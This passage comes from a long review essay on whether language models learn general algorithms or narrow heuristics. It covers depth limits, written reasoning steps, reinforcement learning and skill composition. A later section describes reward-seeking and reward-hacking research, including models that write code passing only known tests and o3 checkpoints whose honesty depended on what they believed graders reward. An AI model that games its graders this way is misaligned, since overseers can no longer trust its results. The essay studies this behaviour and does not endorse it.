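| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | Slightly more at best, and still not one-way routes |
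| About $n$ | Any finite-state machine |
| A polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The results for longer chains assume a somewhat idealized transformer. They also concern what a network could do with the right weights, not whether training would find them.

This theoretical limit doesn't exclude multiplication. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Faith and Fate* that transformers can in principle express every task in the study, including multiplication. So when a network can't multiply four-digit numbers in one pass, the likely cause is its training or its size.

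He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, studied a task to which the limit does apply. The network has to name which of 60 possible orientations an object ends up in after a series of turns. Small transformers that wrote down the orientation after each turn were always right, even with 128 turns. When the team replaced the written steps with filler, accuracy fell to about 1.7%, the same as guessing.

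Other networks had to answer directly, although their training included the correct orientation after every turn. With two layers they could follow about 8 turns, with four about 30, and with eight about 110. So a deeper network can do more in one pass, but it still fails on a long enough series. But limited depth doesn't explain every failure. Networks trained to write fewer steps than there were turns stayed at chance, even though a four-layer network can follow several turns in one pass. Training apparently failed to find a solution that the network could have implemented.

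### Simple rules with a written record

The rules for each step can be very simple. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, studied predictors that choose each token by a weighted sum of the earlier ones. Such a predictor can't directly compute the parity of two bits, $a$ and $b$, because no weighted sum with a single cutoff separates the odd cases from the even ones. But it can do so if it writes one extra bit, $m$, first:

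1. Write $m = 1$ if $a + b \ge 2$, and otherwise 0.
2. Answer 1 if $a + b - 2m \ge 1$, and otherwise 0.

If both bits are 1, then $m$ is 1, the sum in the second step is 0, and the answer is 0. If only one bit is 1, then $m$ is 0 and the answer is 1.

Any efficient computation breaks down into gates of this kind, and the predictor can write the output of one gate at a time. Malach proved that a linear predictor can efficiently learn any such computation from a suitable training text. The text has to include the intermediate steps, which may be long and take a lot of work to produce. Using fewer steps makes each one harder to learn. If each step combines $k$ bits, computing the parity of $n$ bits takes about $n/k$ steps, but with common training methods the time to learn a step grows exponentially with $k$.

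Malach also trained a network without attention on the written steps of four-digit multiplication. It answered 96.9% of unseen problems correctly, compared with 5.3% for GPT-4. The training text used single tokens for pairs such as "3×5", so the network could learn the single-digit products as a table.

A network can carry out long multiplication by repeatedly applying narrow rules, such as "3×5 gives 15", to a written record of its intermediate results. So the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in a model's weights don't show that the model lacks a general procedure when it writes out its work.

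A written-out procedure isn't automatically general. The network also needs rules for finding its place in what it has written, choosing the next step and stopping, and these may work only for input lengths seen in training. Malach's proof allows different weights at each position, so it covers one input length at a time.

### Early failures with written steps

Dziri and colleagues tested whether training on written steps is enough. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems up to a certain size. The model was nearly perfect on new problems of the same sizes but failed on larger ones, even when the training data included every step of long multiplication. Much longer training, which cost $50,000 without written steps and $40,000 with them, did not lead to grokking.

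The model often reached correct answers despite making mistakes in its steps. On four-digit by two-digit problems, a size missing from the training data, 82.3% of its correct answers followed at least one mistake. The problems it solved also shared more partial calculations with the training data than those it got wrong. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the model was matching pieces of familiar calculations instead of applying the procedure.

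They also argued that long chains fail because errors accumulate. If the model never recovers from a mistake, the chance of a correct result shrinks with every step, as it does with all-or-nothing scoring of long answers.

The argument is weaker for models that check and correct their work. If a model makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, but recovers with probability $c$ at each step after a mistake, its chance of being correct at a given step levels off near $c/(c+\epsilon)$ instead of falling to zero. With $\epsilon = 1\%$ and $c = 20\%$, that is about 95%.

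Knowing the separate steps doesn't necessarily help a network learn to combine them. *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* (Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers on addition, multiplication by a single digit, and full multiplication. Learning full multiplication took more examples than learning both simpler tasks from scratch, and including the simpler tasks in training made little difference. In the parity experiments, by contrast, networks learned a 16-bit parity only if they also trained on its four-bit parts.

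### Moving the steps inside the network

A network may be able to learn multiplication from written steps and then answer without writing them. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, first trained GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) to write out the steps before the answer. For 12 × 34, it wrote 48 + 360 and then 408, with the digits of each number reversed. They then removed the steps from the training data a few tokens at a time, starting from the left, until the model had to answer directly.

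| Digits in each number | Accuracy with written steps | Accuracy when trained only on answers | Accuracy after the steps were removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 100% | 0% | 99% |

The written solution for nine-digit multiplication takes 246 tokens, but GPT-2 Small has 12 layers. The model can't be doing one written step per layer, so it must do many in parallel.

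The training failed when Deng and colleagues removed 16 tokens per pass through the data instead of 8, and success sometimes depended on the random seed. The model couldn't multiply 11-digit numbers with all the steps removed. Mistral 7B, a larger model, solved 68% of grade-school word problems with written steps, 51% after the steps were removed and 38% when trained only on answers.

Training on answers alone sometimes works. Deng and colleagues cite a 2-billion-parameter model that reached 90% accuracy on five-digit multiplication, and a GPT-2 Small model that learned to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits from a mixture of short and long problems. They tested their own models on numbers of the same length as the training numbers, so those models' high scores don't show that the internal procedure works at other lengths.

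### Why ordinary training gets stuck

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) compared two small transformers on four-digit multiplication to find out what the written steps contribute. Both had two layers with four attention heads each, and both wrote the answer from right to left. The one trained on answers alone got less than 1% of problems right, and a 12-layer version did no better. The other, trained with written steps that were gradually removed, got 100%.

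In the first layer of the successful network, each attention head attends to one pair of digits at a time and stores information about their product at some position in the text. In the second layer, heads collect the stored products needed to compute the next digit of the answer. For the third digit from the right in 8331 × 5015, they collect 3×5, 3×1 and 1×0, along with the products that determine the incoming carry. The network represents digits by waves with periods of 10, 5 and 2, much like the circular representations of numbers in language models that add.

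A linear probe could read the running total, such as the 49 in column 4, far more accurately from this network than from the unsuccessful one. The unsuccessful network quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, then the third from the right, but never the four in between. Bai and colleagues conclude that training had converged to a solution that ignored some of the distant digits.

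Gathering only some of the products may do little to improve a network's answers. In column 4, leaving out even the small product 3×1 changes the digit from 9 to 6. This looks like the reachability problem that Hubinger and colleagues described, where a circuit doesn't help until most of its parts are in place.

The remedy supports this explanation. The team added a second training target, which required two attention heads to predict the running total at each digit. With this target and no written steps, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy. So the network was already large enough to carry out the procedure, but it needed the extra target to learn it.

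*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) disputes the idea that multiplication is hard because it involves distant digits. When long multiplication is laid out on a grid, each step needs only neighboring cells. Wei trained a 321-parameter network to update such a grid, using binary numbers of 2 to 6 bits. The network repeated the same update until nothing changed, and it got every tested product right for numbers of up to 4,096 bits, 683 times the longest training length.

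This is a clear case of a general algorithm built from a narrow local rule, but the setup supplied much of the solution. The grid already contained the product of every pair of bits, and training supplied the correct next state for every grid, so the network only had to learn how to move values and carry.

Rounding each cell to a whole number after every update was probably important too, because it removed small errors before they could build up. Writing a token has a similar effect, since the model has to output a single symbol. A transformer given the same grid also learned single updates perfectly but failed when it had to repeat them on larger grids. A network can therefore learn every step in its training data without learning a rule it can repeat reliably.

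### What the internal version loses

In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a procedure stays general when a network learns to carry it out internally instead of writing out the steps. Many of their networks did modular addition by keeping a running total. At first, the total was written out after each of 15 to 25 inputs, and the team then gradually removed these written totals.

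Networks with only four layers often learned to answer directly with over 95% accuracy. But they were much less likely than networks that wrote out their steps to stay accurate when the inputs tended to be unusually large or small. In two closely tracked runs, accuracy on such inputs fell as more of the written steps disappeared.

The internal method seems to differ from the written-out one. For a fixed number of parameters, wider networks succeeded more often than deeper ones, which suggests that they combined many inputs at once instead of working through them layer by layer. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that the two methods can differ in this way when a simplified one-layer transformer computes parity. With written steps, it updates the parity one bit at a time, but after training without them, it adds up all the relevant bits and checks whether the total is odd.

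A method like this could explain the failures on unusual inputs. Suppose a network adds 25 random numbers from 0 to 6 and then finds the remainder after division by 7. The total is almost always between 45 and 105, so the network rarely trains on totals like 20 or 140. It might learn the right remainders only for common totals, much as the set of addition rules in the first section had no rule for 270. The team offers a similar explanation, that finding the remainder for many inputs at once is hard to learn reliably from random sequences.

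The parity proof guarantees correct answers on every input, but only because the function that separates odd from even totals is built in. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* also reports, as a theoretical result, that the method keeps the large reduction in training examples that written steps provide.

Language models without this special training may not follow the steps internally. *LLMs do not think step by step in implicit reasoning* reports that probes found hardly any trace of the intermediate steps when models answered directly, and suggests that the models relied on experience instead. However, the probes may have missed the steps.

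### Whether written reasoning is general

Researchers at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that written reasoning has its own limits. They compared models trained to write long chains of thought, such as DeepSeek's R1, with similar models that weren't, such as DeepSeek's V3, on puzzles of increasing size. The models without long chains did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on the largest.

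*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, objected that some of the puzzles had no solution and that the scoring did not distinguish limits on output from limits on reasoning. It also argued that a solution's length is a poor measure of its difficulty, and recommended accepting other kinds of answers. For example, a short program that generates the moves would show that a model has learned the procedure even if it can't list every move.

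One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $N$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^N - 1$ moves. Suppose a model knows the right procedure but makes an uncorrected mistake once in 1,000 moves:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
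| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

A model's accuracy could collapse on long puzzles even if its procedure is general, so a collapse doesn't by itself show that the model relies on heuristics. The objections to that inference don't show that the models had a general procedure either. The mistakes would be more informative. Slips at random points would suggest that a model executes the right procedure unreliably, whereas the same wrong move in similar positions would suggest a faulty rule.

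More recent results also show accuracy falling as problems get longer. A study by He and colleagues described their turning task in words to open-weight Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The largest model, using its full chain of thought, was right 62% of the time after four turns and 29% after eight. Beyond eight turns, no model exceeded 7.5%. Accuracy fell faster than it would have with a constant error rate per turn, which would have given 38% after eight turns and 24% after twelve.

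The prompt may be part of the reason, because it listed what each turn does to all 60 orientations, so problems with more turns generally gave the model more text to search. The small transformers that the team trained on this task didn't have this problem, which shows that transformers can learn the written procedure. The Qwen3 result shows that medium-sized general models don't carry it out reliably from a description, but it is weak evidence about the much stronger models available by late 2026.

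### What models can do without writing

Nobody knows how well a model could do on real mathematics problems in a single pass. He et al. measured how well four open reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, did without their written steps on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Replacing the steps with filler cut accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points. The models still solved 13% to 33% of the problems, and the largest solved the most. The share of problems that depended on the written steps was about the same across sizes.

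The models' final answers seem to come directly from the written text. Shuffling the sentences of a chain barely affected accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the chain. When the team cut off the largest model's chains halfway on problems from the AIME, a harder competition, accuracy was 33%, and the answer already appeared in the first half for 38% of the problems. These tests show how a model uses a finished chain, but not whether it needed the steps in that order to produce the chain.

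Filler tokens don't contain results from earlier steps, so they can't replace written-out reasoning on tasks whose steps must be done in order. But they do give a model more positions at which to compute in parallel, which may be why adding a meaningless count after the question helped Gemini 3 Pro answer two-hop questions.

He and colleagues conclude from the MATH-500 results that larger models solve more problems in a single pass. The largest of the four models was also trained differently from the other three, so size may not be the only reason. The results also don't show how it solved problems without writing out the steps. A model could have learned general circuits that replace several written steps, or it could have more heuristics that make the steps unnecessary on familiar problems. Testing direct answers on problems with unusual lengths or values could help distinguish these explanations,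 because the internalized procedures in Tsilivis and colleagues' work failed on such problems.

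## Reinforcement learning: selecting, combining or unifying skills

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, so in principle the model can discover procedures that no training text contains. The small Sokoban agents learned to plan this way. But a language model already has many skills from pretraining, and reinforcement learning may only teach it to pick the right one more often. Researchers disagree about how often reinforcement learning also teaches a model to combine skills in new ways or to use one strategy that works in every task.

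### How rewards change a model

Most of the experiments use a method called GRPO. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program gives each solution a reward $r_i$ of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The advantage of each solution is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one of eight solutions is right, its advantage is about 2.65, and that of each wrong one is about −0.38. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem.

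A model therefore learns very slowly from problems it almost never solves. If it succeeds once in 10,000 tries, fewer than one in 1,000 groups of eight tries contains a success. It also stops learning from problems that have become easy. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 12,000 mathematics problems. Within 50 steps, it solved more than half of them on every try, and that share later settled at around 75%.

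### What a model can do in many tries

To find out what a model could already do before reward training, researchers let it try each problem many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts (pass@100). A model that seems unable to solve a problem may therefore just solve it rarely.

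Training can raise the success rate on a single try while reducing the number of problems a model can solve at all. Suppose a base model, meaning the model before reward training, solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never:

| Tries per problem | Base model, average of the two problems | Trained model, average of the two problems |
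|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of tries. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 tries. In another experiment, reward training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but pass@256 fell.

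Some of the base models' successes could be lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues read the written solutions to AIME problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time. For five of the six problems they could judge, at least one solution was sound. The pattern also held in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

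Yue and colleagues conclude that reward training made models better at finding solutions they could already produce. The base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions and could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. Six reward-training methods gave similar results. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, did extend the range of problems the base model could solve, so its size was not the limiting factor.

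Relying on fewer strategies doesn't make a model more general if it can no longer solve problems that those strategies don't fit.

However, pass@k can't show whether training has changed the underlying mechanism. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of solving the problem within 512 tries is 39%. If training raises the reliability of each step to 90%, the trained model succeeds 35% of the time on the first try and almost always within 512. It would stay ahead even at large $k$ without having learned a new kind of step. A base model might also catch up by reaching the right answers through unreliable heuristics, even though the trained model uses a better procedure.

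### Replies from longer training

Yue and colleagues left open whether more reward training could eventually make a model surpass its base model. Letting the model write 32 solutions per problem instead of 8 during training improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still overtook it.

Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reward training expands what models can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar case for training with a curriculum, which presents problems in a planned order. A curriculum could help because a model learns only from problems it sometimes solves, and mastering those may bring harder ones within reach. Both arguments are compatible with what Yue and colleagues found in the models they tested, but not with a general claim that reward training can't go beyond the base model.

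### Choosing between known strategies

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) controlled which strategies a model knew beforehand by using arithmetic modulo 11 with scrambled symbols for the numbers. In some problems, the model was given a starting number and a list of operations and had to find the result. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number.

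For example, a problem might be to find an unknown number when adding 3 and then 1 to it gives 3. Working backward, the model subtracts 1 and then 3, which gives −1, or 10 modulo 11. Working forward, it builds the equation $x + 3 + 1 = 3$ and then solves it. Working backward is easier on problems like this one, and working forward is easier when the starting number is known.

The team first fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on written solutions to problems with two to five steps, using one or both strategies. It then gave the model reward training on either short or longer problems. On problems with six to nine steps, the results were:

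| Strategies taught | Before reward training | After reward training on 2–5 steps | After reward training on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

The model that could use both strategies initially used one at random. Within about 40 training steps, it learned to work forward or backward depending on the problem. When 90% of the training problems suited the forward strategy, about 90% of its solutions used that strategy. A strategy can therefore become more common without becoming the model's only method.

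Training also improved the strategies themselves. The model that knew only the backward strategy went from 38.9% to 96.0% on long problems suited to that strategy but stayed at about 12% on the others. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategy emerge. Reward training made an existing strategy work on longer problems and added a way to choose between strategies, but it did not merge the two into one.

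### Combining stored facts with new ones

In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward training could combine two skills: recalling facts learned in training and using facts given in the prompt. They invented biographies of people linked by relations such as spouse and business partner. For example, a model might have to give the occupation of the business partner of a company's new chief editor. The prompt names the editor, and the model has to recall the other facts.

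The team fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model directly on such mixed questions. It answered 90% of new questions correctly when they used familiar chains of relations, and 76% when they combined familiar relations in new ways. Accuracy was 18% when a chain included a relation absent from the training questions, though an appendix gives 8% for what appears to be the same test. Unfamiliar relations therefore reduced accuracy much more than new combinations of familiar ones did.

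Another model learned the two skills separately. At first, it got only 24% to 35% of mixed questions right, but reward training on 12,800 of them nearly doubled its accuracy in all three tests. Models that had learned only one of the skills improved much less on new kinds of questions. So did models that had trained on a small sample of mixed questions, even though their accuracy before reward training was similar.

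The model with both skills did better on familiar chains after further fine-tuning than after reward training, but on unfamiliar relations it was more than twice as accurate after reward training as after fine-tuning.

The benefit of reward training remained even with 512 tries, which Cheng and colleagues take as evidence that the model had learned a new mechanism. As the ten-step example shows, more reliable steps could also explain this. Their error analysis gives more specific evidence. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after reward training, 86% of first errors before training involved facts in the prompt, and they typically came early in the chain. After training, 70% involved recalled facts, and they came much later. The model had become better at moving between the prompt and its memory, but the team didn't identify the circuit responsible.

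### Practicing parts and practicing combinations

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested combinations by linking arithmetic problems, so that the answer to one became a number in the next. Reward training improved accuracy on chains of three to five problems if fine-tuning had included linked pairs. Without those pairs, it did not, although the model could solve the problems separately.

In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) compared copies of a 4-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning on different tasks. The tasks used data structures, which are ways of organizing information in a computer. One copy practiced single operations, such as inserting a number into a list. Another practiced sequences of operations and had to report the final result.

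Practice on single operations transferred poorly to sequences, especially when insertions and deletions alternated. Practice on sequences improved both. The difference was greatest on a task that required merging the results of several branches of calculation. All versions of the model were nearly perfect on the single steps, but the accuracy of the one that had practiced only those steps quickly fell to almost zero as the combined problems got longer.

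He and colleagues explain this with a bound on the probability that a model fails on a whole sequence:

$$P(\text{failure}) \le C\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate on single operations, and $C$ measures how poorly practice on single operations covers the situations that arise during a sequence. If practice covers these situations in the same proportions as the sequence does, $C$ equals the number of steps. For 30 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound is then 30%. If one situation appears in practice only a tenth as often as it should, $C$ is at least 300, and the bound guarantees nothing because it exceeds 100%.

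Transfer in the other direction is easier because a model that gets a whole sequence right usually has to get the first operation right. But even training on sequences brought only modest gains on tasks that required new skills, so the model hadn't learned a general method for data structures.

Xu and colleagues applied the same idea to ordinary mathematics problems. In one example, the first problem is to find the sum of the solutions of $|2n-7|=3$, which is 7. In the combined problem, X is this answer, Y is 6 less than X, and Y replaces a number in the second problem.

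Models trained on linked pairs of problems did better on chains of three than models trained on the original problems. Accuracy was 69% versus 40% for the 4-billion-parameter model, and 78% versus 58% for the largest, 30-billion-parameter model. The gains could reflect better performance on each problem rather than a new ability to combine them. If successes on the three problems were independent, raising accuracy on each from 74% to 89% would be enough to explain the smaller model's result.

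Two control experiments suggest that linking the problems matters. On mathematics and science tests, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 30.3% after training on linked pairs and 28.1% after ordinary training. Joining two problems without a link lowered the average to 24.8%. Giving the model the intermediate answer also removed the benefit, leaving the average at 28.0%. The model seems to gain from having to work out a result and then use it.

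### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in what the models had already practiced and in what earned a reward:

| Experiment | Earlier training | Rewarded task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Recalled facts and prompt facts, separately | Mixed questions | Large gains if the model had both skills |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues, without pairs | Separate arithmetic problems | Chains of 3–5 problems | No improvement |
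| Krishnamurthy and colleagues, with pairs | Separate problems and linked pairs | Chains of 3–5 problems | Gains on the longer chains |
| He and colleagues, single operations | General pretraining and instruction training | Single operations | Little transfer to sequences |
| He and colleagues, sequences | General pretraining and instruction training | Sequences | Gains on sequences, including longer ones |
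| Xu and colleagues | General pretraining | Linked pairs of problems | Gains on chains of three |

Cheng and colleagues' model could already connect chains of two to five facts as one of its separate skills, and reward training had to teach it to switch between two sources. The arithmetic model without linked pairs had to learn how to pass an answer from one problem to another, which may be harder.

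Starting accuracy could matter too. Cheng and colleagues' model already got at least 24% of the mixed questions right, so most groups of attempts would have contained both successes and failures. A model that never completes a chain receives no useful signal, even if it can do each part separately. Researchers could test this explanation by varying how often a model succeeds at the start while keeping its separate skills the same.

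Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that their result is in tension with 2025 work by Lifan Yuan and colleagues, who found that reward training could teach a model to combine text operations it already knew. The result from He and colleagues conflicts less with that work, because their model received no reward for sequences when it practiced single operations. Knowing the single operations may be enough for a model to learn to combine them when it is rewarded for sequences, but not when it only practices them one at a time.

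### When improvement is sudden

Reward training can produce a jump in performance without teaching a new algorithm. When a useful strategy is rare, most groups of attempts contain no success and so don't change the model. Once the strategy becomes slightly more common, more groups contain a success, and training reinforces the strategy faster. Accuracy can therefore stay low for a long time and then rise quickly, even if the model could already use the strategy at the start. The rapid switch between forward and backward arithmetic shows how quickly a model can learn to select a strategy it already has.

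The evidence for a new algorithm would be more convincing if the model learned to solve problems that the base model never solved in a very large number of tries. After its performance jumps, the model should also solve longer or otherwise unfamiliar versions of those problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found no such case in their own experiments, but they cite ProRL, where new abilities appear to emerge from continued training on hard problems. They say that how this happens is perhaps the most important question their work leaves open.

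### A strategy for every environment

A model could keep its skills separate and still learn one strategy for deciding how to use them. For example, it could work out what the grader will reward and do that. Researchers call this reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from reward-hacking, which means earning reward through actions the designers didn't intend. A program that steers a boat in circles to collect points is reward-hacking, even though it has no representation of a grader. A model that avoids cheating only because it expects the grader to detect it is reward-seeking but not reward-hacking.

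Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the tricks that current models use to score well, such as writing code that passes only the known tests, as "still somewhat incoherent". But it argues that these tricks increasingly resemble a general motive to do well in training and evaluations. If so, one strategy may be replacing many separate tricks.

Varied training could favor this kind of strategy. Suppose that in each training environment, a narrow habit starts out 10,000 times as common as reward-seeking, and both earn full reward. Training can double the weight of a strategy 20 times in total. Each habit benefits only from training in its own environment, while reward-seeking benefits from all of it:

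| Training environments | Doublings for each habit | Doublings for reward-seeking | Final share of reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 9% |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 87% |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 96% |

This is only an illustration, and it assumes that reward-seeking transfers perfectly between environments. *Physics of RL* presents a mathematical toy model in which reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at first, provided the environments are varied enough. Hubinger and colleagues argue similarly that learned search becomes more useful as the number of situations grows. But variety could also favor other strategies that help in many environments, such as careful reasoning and arithmetic.

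Teun van der Weij and colleagues propose a broader framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It separates the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. For a fixed amount of computation, the framework predicts that more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Which strategy becomes dominant in a real model still depends on how often the model tries each one and how much reward each one earns.

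A trait can also spread without helping a model at all. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In a simple form, the change in the average level of a trait $t$ is

$$\Delta \bar{t} = \frac{\text{Cov}(t,r)}{\bar{r}}$$

where $r$ is reward and $\bar{r}$ is its average. Suppose half of a model's solutions are polite, and 60% of the polite ones succeed compared with 40% of the others. The covariance is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.5, so politeness rises by 10 percentage points, to 60%. The equation gives the same result whether politeness helped or just happened to accompany better solutions. In simulations with the same reward function throughout, traits that went along with better solutions became more common, and traits that went along with worse ones became rarer. So a trait that appears in many tasks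 after reward training isn't necessarily a general strategy for solving them.

### Testing whether a model follows its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. In one version of the test, they used two ways of writing a loop in Python, list comprehensions and for-loops:

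1. They wrote fictional documents, such as news articles and academic papers, which implied that graders reward list comprehensions but that another authority prefers for-loops. The other authority could be users or OpenAI's leadership, for example.
2. They wrote a second set with the preferences reversed and fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often they used list comprehensions.

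The grader gap is the difference between the two copies. If the first copy uses list comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points. A model that follows the other authority has a negative gap. Setting the two authorities against each other helps rule out the possibility that the documents merely made list comprehensions more familiar or led the model to think everyone preferred them.

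The team applied the test to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. Across three features of coding style, the grader gap tended to grow as reward training continued. When the documents put two other authorities in conflict, the gap stayed near zero, so the model hadn't simply become more obedient.

Beliefs about the grader also affected honesty. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete its task. The documents had described graders as rewarding either honesty or finishing the task at all costs, and this difference affected the late checkpoint's honesty much more than the early one's.

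The team checked the method on models with known tendencies. Training gpt-oss-120b to reward-hack raised its average grader gap for list comprehensions from 33 to 86 points. On short programming tasks, the test also correctly identified which authority three other models had learned to please.

The two copies learned opposite preferences, so a fixed habit of writing list comprehensions can't explain these results. They are good evidence that o3 had learned to use information about its grader in more than one kind of task. They don't show that one circuit was responsible, or that this circuit replaced other skills such as programming, which a reward-seeking model still needs.

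The result may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reward training, and didn't find the effect. The models differ in too many ways to tell why the results differ. Redwood Research also cautions in *Fitness-Seekers* that training is far from certain to produce such motives.

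Reward training can spread other broad tendencies. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) rewarded GPT-OSS-20B for traits such as truthfulness, and the model improved in areas left out of training and on separate alignment tests. The effects were much weaker in other models. They attribute this mainly to the quality of their training data and to newer models having less room to improve.

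### Famous proofs and ordinary research

The strongest models of late 2026 excel at mathematics but do less well on open-ended work. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that a system running an unreleased Anthropic model had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a major problem in optimization, and Gil Kalai discussed the result in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026).

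That same month, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones.

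We would expect this pattern if reinforcement learning strengthened many separate skills, mainly those a program can grade. But a model with one general reasoning ability could also show it. When a program can check proofs, a system can try many times and keep a proof that passes. A research report has no such checker, so the model has to recognize its best attempt itself. Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

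Epoch AI's comparison of two leading models is harder to explain with a single level of ability. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied on its index of benchmarks, but Astra scored 17 points lower on the real tasks. So open-ended work must require at least some ability that varies separately from what the benchmarks measure. This could be a large set of skills or just one, such as judging the quality of one's own work.

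Test scores alone can't settle this. Researchers could test it more directly by giving a model further reinforcement learning only on proofs, then measuring its open-ended research with the same tools and number of tries. If the research improved, they could ablate the parts of the network that had changed. If the model then got worse at both proofs and research, that would suggest shared machinery, though that machinery could still be a widely used heuristic.
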